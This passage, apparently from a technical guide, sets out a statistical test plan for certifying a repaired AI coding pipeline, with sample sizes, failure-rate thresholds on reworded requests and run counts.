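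Small regular samples can detect a large rise in the failure rate. Suppose a team checks 60 random requests a week and raises an alarm if three or more fail. At a true failure rate of 1%, the alarm would go off by chance in about 2% of weeks. If the rate jumped to 10%, the alarm would go off within a week 95% of the time. A rise from 1% to 2% could go unnoticed for months, so the certificate should also have an expiry date.

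### A worked test plan

Suppose a team has repaired a coding pipeline that solves about 97% of its users' requests. The team wants to show that the repaired version fails on at most 5% of reworded requests and is at most 3 percentage points worse than the old version on the original requests. The team has records of 60 earlier failures.

| Step | Runs |
|---|---|
| Run the 60 old failures ten times on each version | 1,200 |
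| Repeat the search on each version, with 200 mutants and ten runs per mutant | 4,000 |
| Run 600 random user requests once on each version | 1,200 |
| Run one rewording of each of the 600 requests on the repaired version | 600 |
| Total | 7,000 |

The team first tests the repair on the old failures and runs the search, because it may find problems and change the repair again. It then freezes the pipeline and writes down the six items of the certificate before opening the sample of 600 requests. The rewordings come from operators that the repair doesn't use, and two people check each rewording before any results are known.

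To meet the 5% bound, at most 20 of the 600 reworded requests may fail. A pipeline with a true failure rate of 2.5% would pass this test about 92% of the time.

Whether the repaired version passes depends partly on how many results change between the two versions. If 48 of the 600 requests change, it passes with 27 losses and 21 gains, but not with 28 and 20. If the two versions are equally good, the repaired one passes about 83% of the time. A less stable pipeline needs a larger sample. If 22% of results changed between runs, as in a typical setup in the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, an equally good repaired version would need about 1,500 requests to have an 80% chance of passing.

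Many pipelines fail on far more than 5% of requests, however the requests are worded. For these pipelines, the team could certify how many extra failures rewording causes. The plan already includes the necessary runs, because the repaired version attempts each of the 600 requests in both wordings.

The certificate requires only 1,800 of the 7,000 runs, and the rest are for finding and fixing problems. The oracle may take the most work, since requests from users don't come with tests. If writing tests takes 15 minutes per request, 600 requests take 150 hours. The team should write the tests before it sees any programs, so that the pipeline's output can't influence what counts as correct.

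If 21 or more reworded requests fail, the team can use them to improve the pipeline, but it can't use those 600 requests to certify the next version. The team has to draw a new sample and repeat the 1,800 runs.
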